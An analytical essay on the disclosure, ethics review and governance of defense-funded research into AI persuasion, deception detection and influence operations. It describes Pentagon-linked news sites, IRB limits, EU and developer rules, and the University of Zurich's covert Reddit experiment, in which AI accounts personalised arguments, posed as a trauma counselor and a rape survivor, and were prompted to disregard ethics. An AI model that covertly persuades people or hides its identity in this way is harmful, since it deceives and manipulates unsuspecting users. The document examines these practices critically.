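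The paper does not report whether the participants knew that DARPA was paying. Telling them would hardly have spoiled the experiment, since they already knew about the bot and were looking for lies. People who would refuse to help a military agency are the ones who need to be told, even though telling them might have put off some volunteers.

The CTRL-D study raises a different problem because it had no new subjects. The researchers used lies that players had labelled in an earlier project, along with Meta's collection of 40,000 games from a public Diplomacy website. Most of the people who wrote those messages could not have guessed that a defense agency would later fund research on them. Asking tens of thousands of players for new consent is impractical, but the website could list the studies that use its games and who pays for them.

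According to Russell, teams in IARPA's TRUST program had to obtain informed consent from participants, and the agency would receive no raw data. Outside testers could keep access to the data for no more than 12 months after the work ended. These rules protect privacy, but they don't settle how much volunteers should be told about the eventual use of the research. Someone might agree to wear a heart-rate sensor for a study of trust and still object to helping build a tool for vetting job applicants.

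### The right to publish and the right to review

American policy makes it hard for an agency to suppress the results of unclassified university research. The main rule is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985. The government feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from American laboratories, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed only a little to the losses.

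The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency must decide whether to classify the work before it makes an award, and must review its awards periodically in case classification becomes necessary. If it does not classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, except where a statute allows. So an agency that worries about a paper on persuasion generally has to classify the work or let the researchers publish.

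The government has had to restate the rule repeatedly. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole for government control. In 2001, the White House confirmed in the *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that the policy was still in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a 2008 Defense Department memorandum that reaffirmed the policy after complaints about restrictions added since the September 11 attacks. The department issued a nearly identical one in 2010, and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) could see no obvious reason for it. Officials may have kept adding restrictions that the policy did not allow.

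NSDD-189 limits what the government can hide, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what the research is for. The Department of War's current security checks don't require this either. They use the directive's definition of fundamental research and screen proposals for foreign recruitment programs, foreign funding, patents filed abroad and ties to listed organizations (Department of War, 2026). None of these factors concerns how someone might misuse the results.

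Under the screening rules, a foreign recruitment program can count as "malign" if it requires a scientist to leave the federal sponsor out of a paper's acknowledgments. The department is right to treat that as a warning sign, though the Air Force once treated its own sponsorship of Project Revere as classified.

A funder can also control publication through the terms of an award. IARPA told TRUST bidders on a slide that it wanted them to publish, and Russell added that "if you're not publishing, we will want to know why". But on the same slide IARPA warned that sensitive information might need approval before publication and that any award could require pre-publication review. It also suggested sending officials a copy of each paper.

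Sending a copy gives the agency notice, whereas an approval requirement lets it delay or block a result. Such a requirement is also hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which protects research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. An agency could therefore argue that work needing its permission was never fundamental research. The 2008 and 2010 memoranda do not help here because they were addressed to the Defense Department, and IARPA is not part of it.

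Suppose a TRUST team finds that its sensor works in calm conversations but fails under stress, and that anyone who has just run upstairs can fool it. If the sponsor's reviewer removes the method of fooling the sensor, that may protect a useful tool. If the reviewer also removes the failure under stress, readers will think the tool is better than it is. Readers can't detect either deletion, so they should at least know that the sponsor had the power to make one.

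### From a named military sponsor to a generic notice

The audience of an influence operation has to rely on an attribution label, a notice of who paid for a message or site, because it can't consult a funding note. The labels on the Pentagon-linked news sites have become less informative over time.

| Period | Examples | Sponsor named on the website |
|---|---|---|
| From 2009 | Al-Shorfa, Mawtani | The US military |
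| From 2016–17 | Al-Mashareq, Diyaruna | US Central Command |
| After August 2022 | Surviving sites from the older network | The US government |
| From 2023 | Al-Fassel, Pishtaz News | The US government |

The original sites belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. DiResta and Perrino (2022) report in *U.S. Influence Operations* that all of them disclosed their military backing. The disclosures were not conspicuous, though. *When Military Public Relations Professionals Enter the News Business* describes eight Pentagon sites designed to look like ordinary news sites such as CNN's, and concludes that one of them, Setimes.com, was better at public relations than at news.

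Congress ended the initiative's funding in fiscal year 2014, when it cost $22 million a year. Auditors had criticized its lack of coordination with embassies and its uncertain results. Successor sites appeared in late 2016 and early 2017, some under new names but with the old social media accounts. DiResta and Perrino found hardly any press coverage of this revival and could not identify the program behind it. Some legislators may have learned about it in private, but the public had little chance to ask why a canceled project had returned.

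The new sites named Central Command on their "About" pages, but their Instagram, Twitter and Telegram accounts had no obvious notice of the connection. After researchers exposed the network in August 2022, the surviving sites stopped naming the command. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) traced the change through archived pages. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, which began in 2023, use the same wording, describing themselves as the product of "an international media organization" that is "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government".

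The notice is true, but it would also fit Voice of America, a civilian broadcaster. A reader who found it might picture a similar newsroom rather than a military command's contractor. If the people who wrote it wanted that impression, they were paltering, which means misleading with a true statement. Their motive is unknown because the sites, Central Command and the Defense Department did not answer The Intercept.

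Websites can evidently still name the military as a sponsor. CENTCOM Citadel, a similar site, has a notice of its Pentagon sponsorship at the bottom of its homepage.

The notice is also missing or hard to find where most people would see the material. The Intercept found none on either outlet's Instagram account, although Meta's policy is to label state-controlled media. On YouTube, viewers have to open the channel's page and expand a section to see it. X dropped its labels for government media in 2023. DiResta found that Meta had flagged several of the network's advertisements for running without a required disclaimer.

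A notice's placement can greatly affect how many people see it. Suppose a million people see a post, 1% of them open the article, and 1% of those open the "About" page, where the notice appears. Only 100 people would see the notice, however well it was worded, while a short label on the post would be visible to all million.

### What readers and Grok could work out

Some readers noticed something wrong. One asked in Spanish who was paying to advertise a post from Entorno Diario, the network's site for Latin America, and a Farsi speaker said Pishtaz News seemed "strangely promoted". But guesses about the sponsor were usually mistaken. Users who attached a public correction to an Entorno Diario post blamed bot farms run by defenders of the government. Another user repeatedly asked Grok whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist".

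DiResta counted about 31 fact-checking replies from Grok to 24 people on Entorno Diario's posts. The replies could help people test an article's argument. One person used Grok over four posts to challenge a story blaming China for deforestation in Bolivia, and concluded that livestock farming was the main cause. But Grok never named the American funder. People generally asked it whether a claim was true, and a publisher can hide its interest in a story even when the story's claims are true.

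A chatbot could do better by checking the publisher as well as the claim, but on these sites it would have found only the generic notice. To link the sites to the military, DiResta had to compare their code, tracking tags and advertising records, which is too much to expect of someone reading on a phone.

Specialists cited the sites too. The Intercept found references to Al-Fassel in an academic journal, a Swedish defense research agency's annual report and a submission to a United Nations committee. Such citations pass the site's claims to readers who will probably never see the notice of who sponsors it, even if the citing author did. Umud Shokri, an energy analyst whom Al-Fassel quoted, said he had not known of its link to the US government and had not given it an interview.

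A real person's undisclosed role can mislead readers in much the same way. *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, identified retired officers with large online followings who held unannounced Pentagon positions. Records showed that one of them, Rob Maness, had an active department e-mail address in late August. That week he published an article calling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "outrage" over a military education decision "justified", without mentioning a government role.

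The report does not show that the Pentagon paid for or directed any commentary. Another of the men, Thomas Anderson, said his government work had ended in July and concerned only a task force on military colleges. He also said that no government source had ever paid for his writing. But an American who reads praise of the defense secretary has good reason to want to know that its author works for the secretary's department, even if the praise is sincere.

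### Arguments for and against telling people more

DiResta and Perrino argue for open attribution on practical as well as moral grounds. They think the small benefit of the fake accounts was not worth the damage to American credibility. Open attribution also gives people someone to complain to. A Lebanese reader who finds an error in an article that names the command behind it knows which officials to ask for a correction.

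Roy Revie, who studied the original sites as a doctoral student, thought even their open labels were inadequate. He argued that a notice on an "About" page lets the Defense Department claim full transparency while "putting the onus onto the user" to find out who is speaking. The evidence on readers supports his argument.

One objection to disclosure is that people may reject an accurate message because of who sent it. State Department officials worried that readers in northern Africa who were "sensitive to foreign military presence" might react badly to news sites run by the military. Hovland and Weiss's experiment with trusted and distrusted sources suggests that this concern is realistic. But if knowing who paid for a story would change how readers judge it, the sponsor is relevant to them. Where readers would distrust the military as a source, an embassy can write and publish an accurate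 article under its own name.

Another objection is that disclosure helps adversaries. A clear label makes a site easier for a hostile government to block, and a detailed account of a research program could expose what the military can't yet do. The second concern justifies keeping some details secret, such as the weaknesses of a particular sensor, but it is a poor reason to leave the research's general purpose out of a published paper. Anyone who wants to misuse CTRL-D already has its formulas, and learning that the Pentagon might use it in training would help them very little.

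Some undercover work would be impossible if the accounts were labeled. DiResta and Perrino leave open whether undisclosed accounts might be justified for infiltrating closed terrorist groups. Such an exception would not cover a news site that buys advertisements to reach the general public, and officials could still tell legislators about the infiltration in secret.

The danger to local staff is more serious. The original sites hired writers in the regions they covered, and a journalist in Yemen or Iran could face prison or worse for working for the American military. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines across the newer sites, and notes that some may be pseudonyms that protect local writers. But a site can name its sponsor while hiding its writers' names. Hiding the sponsor can also put people at risk. A local expert who is quoted without knowing who runs the site, as Shokri was,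 could later have to explain to the police why he appeared in American military propaganda.

Defensive research may also suffer from the stigma of military funding. A newsroom might avoid a good forgery detector because DARPA paid for it, or students might refuse to take part in a study that would help protect people from scams. Explaining the purpose of the research should reduce this problem, because suspicious readers who see only an award number are left to imagine the worst. Some people will still object, as they are entitled to. But concealing the funding can do more damage than disclosing it if people find out, as they did with Project Camelot.

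A disclosure requirement could also produce boilerplate. Most research on language could have some military application, so readers would learn very little from a general statement to that effect. A useful statement has to be specific to the study.

### A model disclosure statement

The statement below is this reference's own illustration. The study, the program and all the details are invented.

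> DARPA paid for this study with an award of $640,000 from its Fair Offer program. In its call for proposals, the agency asked for software that warns negotiators about deceptive offers, and named military advisers as likely users. It has told us of no other planned use. Someone could reverse our scoring method to find deceptive offers that people are likely to accept, so we have published the method and its error rates, but not the trained model. DARPA had the right to read this paper 30 days before we submitted it, but not to change or block it. It requested no changes. Before the 60 participants agreed to take part, we told them that DARPA was paying, that some of their partners would be software, and that the results might help train military negotiators. We have given DARPA no names or messages. We last updated this statement on 2 November 2026.

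The statement takes about a minute to read. It lists separately the agency's published aims, what the agency told the researchers privately, and the misuse the researchers foresee, since the three may differ. If the agency won't discuss its plans, the researchers can write that they asked and received no answer.

The sentence about reversing the scoring method is more useful than a general warning about misuse, because readers can check whether withholding the model would prevent that particular misuse. It might not, since a capable team could train its own model from the published method. The researchers would then have to defend their decision to publish.

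A statement like this can't reveal a use that the agency has kept from the researchers, or one that another agency thinks of later, so it has a date. If Special Operations Command adopted the software two years later and the researchers found out, they could add a line to the online version.

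## Review: who can stop or change a project

Disclosing a project's purpose doesn't give people the power to stop it. In university research on persuasion and deception, the institutional review board (IRB) has the clearest power to refuse a project, though that power covers only some of the risks. The IRB is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

### What an ethics board checks

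The rules for defense research are in part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the Defense Department's version of a rule that many federal agencies share. A review board must have at least five members, including someone from a nonscientific field and someone with no tie to the institution. Members can't take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

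Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects and the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. It also checks consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects. The board can demand changes, refuse approval, or halt an approved study if the researchers ignore its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected.

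A single reviewer may approve some kinds of minimal-risk research, though only the full board can reject it. Other studies are exempt, including "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to in advance. The rule gives playing an online game as an example, so some experiments with Diplomacy bots might qualify. Researchers may mislead people about the purpose of an exempt study only if those people have agreed beforehand to be misled.

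Defense-funded studies then go through a second check under Defense Department Instruction 3216.02, which covers DARPA and other agencies, according to Duke University Health System (2026). A federal employee reviews the paperwork even for exempt studies, according to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*. Most research abroad and all classified research on human subjects need a further review within the department. Consent forms must name the department as the funder. If researchers break the rules, the department can suspend the award, withhold payment or contact the journals that published the work.

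In its 2011 call for SMISC, the social media program, DARPA told bidders to expect IRB review to take one to three months and the department's review to take three to six more. Together, the two reviews could take four to nine months of a three-year program, and researchers could not spend DARPA money on human subjects until they had every approval.

The second check mostly repeats the first, since the department's reviewer is there to confirm that the study meets the department's rules for protecting subjects. The instruction's definition of human-subject research also excludes some activities, such as an evaluation of a Defense Department program whose results go only to the officials responsible for that program. An influence unit that compared two versions of a message during a live campaign could argue that it was evaluating a program, and no IRB would see the test.

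### The risk that boards leave out

Under part 219, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. But the board does weigh the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It can therefore count a persuasion study's valuable findings as a benefit without counting what people might do with them as a risk.

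Suppose a laboratory trains a chatbot to turn people against a foreign port deal and tests it on 500 paid volunteers. The review board asks whether the conversations might upset anyone, whether the volunteers can leave, and who will see their answers. It approves the study, perhaps rightly. The sponsor might later give the chatbot to a military unit that uses it on a million people near the port. None of them would be research subjects, and the board had no duty to consider them.

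Published ethics statements follow the same pattern. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants consented to talk to a language model that had a hidden incentive to influence them, and the researchers disclosed the incentive and the study's purpose afterward. Participants in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) could stop at any time and learned after the experiment that their partner was a language model. An IRB approved both studies. The second paper's discussion section covers dual use, meaning helpful and harmful applications of the same results. Its data and code are public.

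In a large British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to be more persuasive. Committees at Oxford and MIT and a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the experiment. The team put its code and replication materials online. The approvals alone don't show whether anyone weighed the risk of publishing a training method for persuasion.

There are good reasons for the clause on long-range effects. A local IRB knows little about foreign propaganda, and members who could refuse a study over its social consequences might block work on policing or immigration because they disliked the likely findings. But if the IRB is the wrong body to judge these effects, some other body has to judge them.

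### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

The team's write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model estimated from that person's last 100 posts and comments. The third was trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply, and it usually went up about 15 minutes after the post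 appeared.

| Source of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. However, their analysis covered only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because the rest were later deleted. If the three versions were about equally common, the accounts won roughly 70 deltas on those 478 posts. Even if they had won none on the deleted posts, their overall rate would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate.

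The AI was therefore probably better than the average commenter, though it had the advantage of writing 16 drafts, which most commenters don't do. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. These posters had asked for counterarguments, so the result doesn't conflict with the eight-week chatbot experiment described earlier, in which quietly persuading people who hadn't asked for it barely worked.

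Guessing people's personal details, the most intrusive part of the study, raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for this step, in which the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

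The accounts also posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some kind of identity. The researchers reviewed each comment for harm, so they chose to allow these claims.

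### What the Zurich committee could do

The write-up says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university's account, reported by 404 Media, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the team broke the platform's rules.

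The committee may also have lacked full information. It had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarization that included the forum chatbots as one of four studies, according to a university statement quoted by Ho (2025) in The Washington Post. Search Engine Journal reported that, according to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched from the value-based arguments the committee had authorized to personalized ones.

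The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews that would include consulting platform communities in advance. It told the moderators that it had no authority to block publication and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, but the write-up had already circulated, so withholding the final paper concealed little.

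The Zurich researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They could have studied much of the question in other ways. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, and the eight-week chatbot experiment tested hidden persuasion on volunteers who knew they were in a study. Neither method shows exactly how unsuspecting forum users react, which was the Zurich team's best argument for secrecy.

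In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, listed what she would have checked about the study. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the lack of consent. Participants should learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. But she admitted she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist.

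Defense funding would have made this experiment harder to run. Section 980 of title 10 of the US Code bars the Defense Department from paying for experiments on people who have not consented in advance, with waivers only for certain medical research. An American institutional review board's refusal would also have been binding. But if the team had recruited 478 willing volunteers, a board could have approved the study without asking who might later use a system that writes 16 replies and posts the most persuasive one.

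### Advisers, frameworks and conferences

DARPA has outside lawyers, ethicists and other specialists advise some of its programs on ethical, legal and social implications. They can get involved early, when a design is still easy to change, and they can consider people who will never be research subjects. But they have no veto, so a program manager who disagrees with them can go ahead unless someone higher in the agency objects.

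At DARPA's request, the National Academies proposed a more systematic approach in *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014). Agencies would screen every proposal for ethical and social problems and examine the worrying ones more closely. They would also monitor projects after work began, because researchers can't foresee every use at the start. A senior official would be accountable for the process. The framework is advice, so agencies don't have to adopt any of it.

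Two calls for proposals from before 2014 show the gap it was meant to fill. DARPA judged SMISC proposals on technical merit, relevance to its mission and realistic costs, but not on ethics. IARPA's five criteria for TRUST, its program on judging trustworthiness, also left out ethics. But Russell told bidders at a briefing that IARPA could reject a proposal with weak privacy safeguards, and that the program manager and a civil liberties office would review the program every year. That office was well placed to notice if a sensor for studying trust was turning into a tool for screening employees, though the briefing does not mention whether the office could stop the work.

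AI conferences have ethics reviews too. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics specialists, and the program chairs make the final decision. The chairs can ask for changes or, in rare cases, reject the paper. The review can improve a vague statement about misuse, but by then the researchers have built the system and the sponsor may already have a copy. Authors can also post a rejected paper online.

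### What biology does differently

Biologists in the United States have faced stricter rules because some of their experiments could help someone start an epidemic. Under policies from 2012 and 2014, a project needed special review if it used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and could produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist drugs.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. It covered many more pathogens and created a stricter category for work that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The scientist would assess the project first, and a committee at their institution would check that assessment. The funding agency would then have to approve a plan for reducing the risk. For projects in the stricter category, the agency's parent department would also have to review the project before it received money.

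On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible. Violators could lose federal research funding for up to five years. So biology has no settled system to copy, but under both versions officials can refuse to fund research because of what others might do with the results.

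The list of agents doesn't carry over to persuasion research, because nearly any study of advertising, teaching or public health could help a propagandist. Propaganda may also wear down trust over years with no single event to investigate, whereas an escaped virus can cause an outbreak that doctors trace to its source. Containment is harder too, because a persuasive model small enough to download can be copied without limit.

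A list of activities would fit better than a list of agents. For instance, a project could need review if it does any of the following:

- trains software on measurements of how much it changes people's beliefs or actions
- builds software that starts conversations under a false identity
- names an influence unit as a likely user

The first trigger would cover the persuasion training in the British experiment. The second would cover the "offensive" mode of SIENNA, DARPA's scam-fighting bot, in which the bot writes to people first. Software that detects forged photographs would need no extra review. The first trigger would also cover software that learns to persuade smokers to quit, so reviewers would need a quick way to clear harmless work.

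Biology's sequence of reviewers is also worth copying. The scientist reviews the project first because they know the work best, but they have an interest in approving it, so a committee at their institution can challenge their judgment and the funder can withhold the money. The last step is weaker for persuasion research because the funder may be the organization that wants the capability.

### Europe's ban and its military exclusion

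The European Union regulates use instead. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of her savings plainly meets that condition, but one that makes thousands of people slightly more hostile to an ally may not, even if the combined effect is large.

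Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act would therefore not cover a contractor running an influence operation for an army, though it would cover an advertising agency using the same software for a political client. If the contractor later sold the software for civilian use, the Act would apply to that use.

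The European governments that wanted the exclusion from the AI Act had a serious argument. National security remains their own responsibility under the EU treaties, and an army may need to deceive an enemy. But the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies whether the target is an enemy officer or a civilian reading the news. National law may still limit an operation that the AI Act doesn't cover.

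### What AI developers forbid

Companies that sell language models also set limits. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's policies restrict disinformation and false online engagement, and require customers to tell people when they are talking to an automated system. By that description, the Zurich accounts, some of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, look like a violation that the rules failed to prevent. A company can close an account within minutes, faster than any review board can act, but only after it discovers the violation. The Zurich team also used Llama 3.1, which people can download and run without its developer's involvement.

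Refusals built into a model are harder to ignore than a written usage policy. GPT-5.2 refused requests in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, which shows that a developer can make a model decline such work. But the developer can also supply a different version to a chosen customer.

Anthropic wrote an exception of this kind in 2024. It said it might let selected government agencies use its models to analyze foreign intelligence, but it still banned them from using the models for disinformation campaigns. The Pentagon has since pushed for fewer limits. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Congress has explicitly authorized clandestine military influence operations abroad, so a supplier that accepted this language without exceptions would have little basis for refusing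 to support them.

The Pentagon's position has some merit. Elected officials are accountable for military policy in a way that a software company is not, and a commander can't rely on a supplier that may change its rules next month. But if companies defer to the law, review has to happen inside government.

### Where to put the review

An agency could review a project when it writes the solicitation, when it awards the money, when researchers want to publish, or when it hands the results to operators. TRUST, a detection project, and SIENNA, a dialogue agent, show what reviewers might catch at each stage.

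| Point of review | TRUST | SIENNA |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | Could add a limit on false alarms and ask whom the agency would screen | Could forbid bots from contacting people first |
| Award | Could reject weak consent or privacy plans | Could miss the offensive mode if the proposal did not include it |
| Publication | Might remove ways to fool the sensor, or hide its flaws | Might withhold the scripts, but the sponsor would keep the software |
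| Transfer to operators | Could require tests on a population in which few people are untrustworthy | Could forbid use against people who have attacked nobody |

Review is easiest at solicitation, because nobody has built anything and a change means rewriting a few sentences. It would still slow a fast program, such as the one for Diplomacy agents, which gave bidders less than a month. Officials can't predict what researchers will find, which is the main objection to review at this stage, but they can predict some of what they are asking for. A reviewer of the SMISC call, for example, could have asked whether the bots on DARPA's list of technologies would disclose who ran them.

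Review at award takes more work because someone has to read each proposal closely. If it ran alongside the existing human-subject checks, it might add little delay. Scientists could fairly object that the reviewers would be guessing about uses years away and might reject unusual ideas to protect themselves. Projects also change, as SIENNA and the Zurich experiment show, so researchers would have to report major changes, such as a new mode that contacts strangers, before making them. TRUST and the Diplomacy program both had an optional second phase, and the decision to fund such a phase is a natural time to review a project again.

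Publication review harms science the most and probably brings the smallest benefit. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of papers on bird flu viruses that they had made transmissible between ferrets. The board reversed itself the next year, and both papers appeared. Outside scientists need details to find mistakes. The 1985 directive on fundamental research also generally prevents an agency from restricting unclassified results of this kind. A narrower option, as in the model disclosure statement, is to withhold only a trained model or ready-made scripts, but that wouldn't limit the sponsor's own use.

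Transfer is the best time for a binding review, because by then officials know what the software does, who wants it and whom the recipient plans to use it on. Reviewers would need security clearances and would have to work quickly in an emergency. They could, for example, let a team studying negotiation have TRUST's sensors but refuse them to an office screening job applicants. They could let a fraud unit use SIENNA on condition that the software answers only suspected attackers and that a person checks doubtful cases.

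The strongest objection to a review inside the military is that it could become a formality, or that commanders could get permission to bypass it, as they did with the State Department's review in 2019. To make that harder, reviewers could come from outside the command that wants the software, and Congress could receive a notice, classified if necessary, whenever an official overruled them. A command could also avoid the review by copying published methods or buying a commercial product, so the review would have to cover purchases too.
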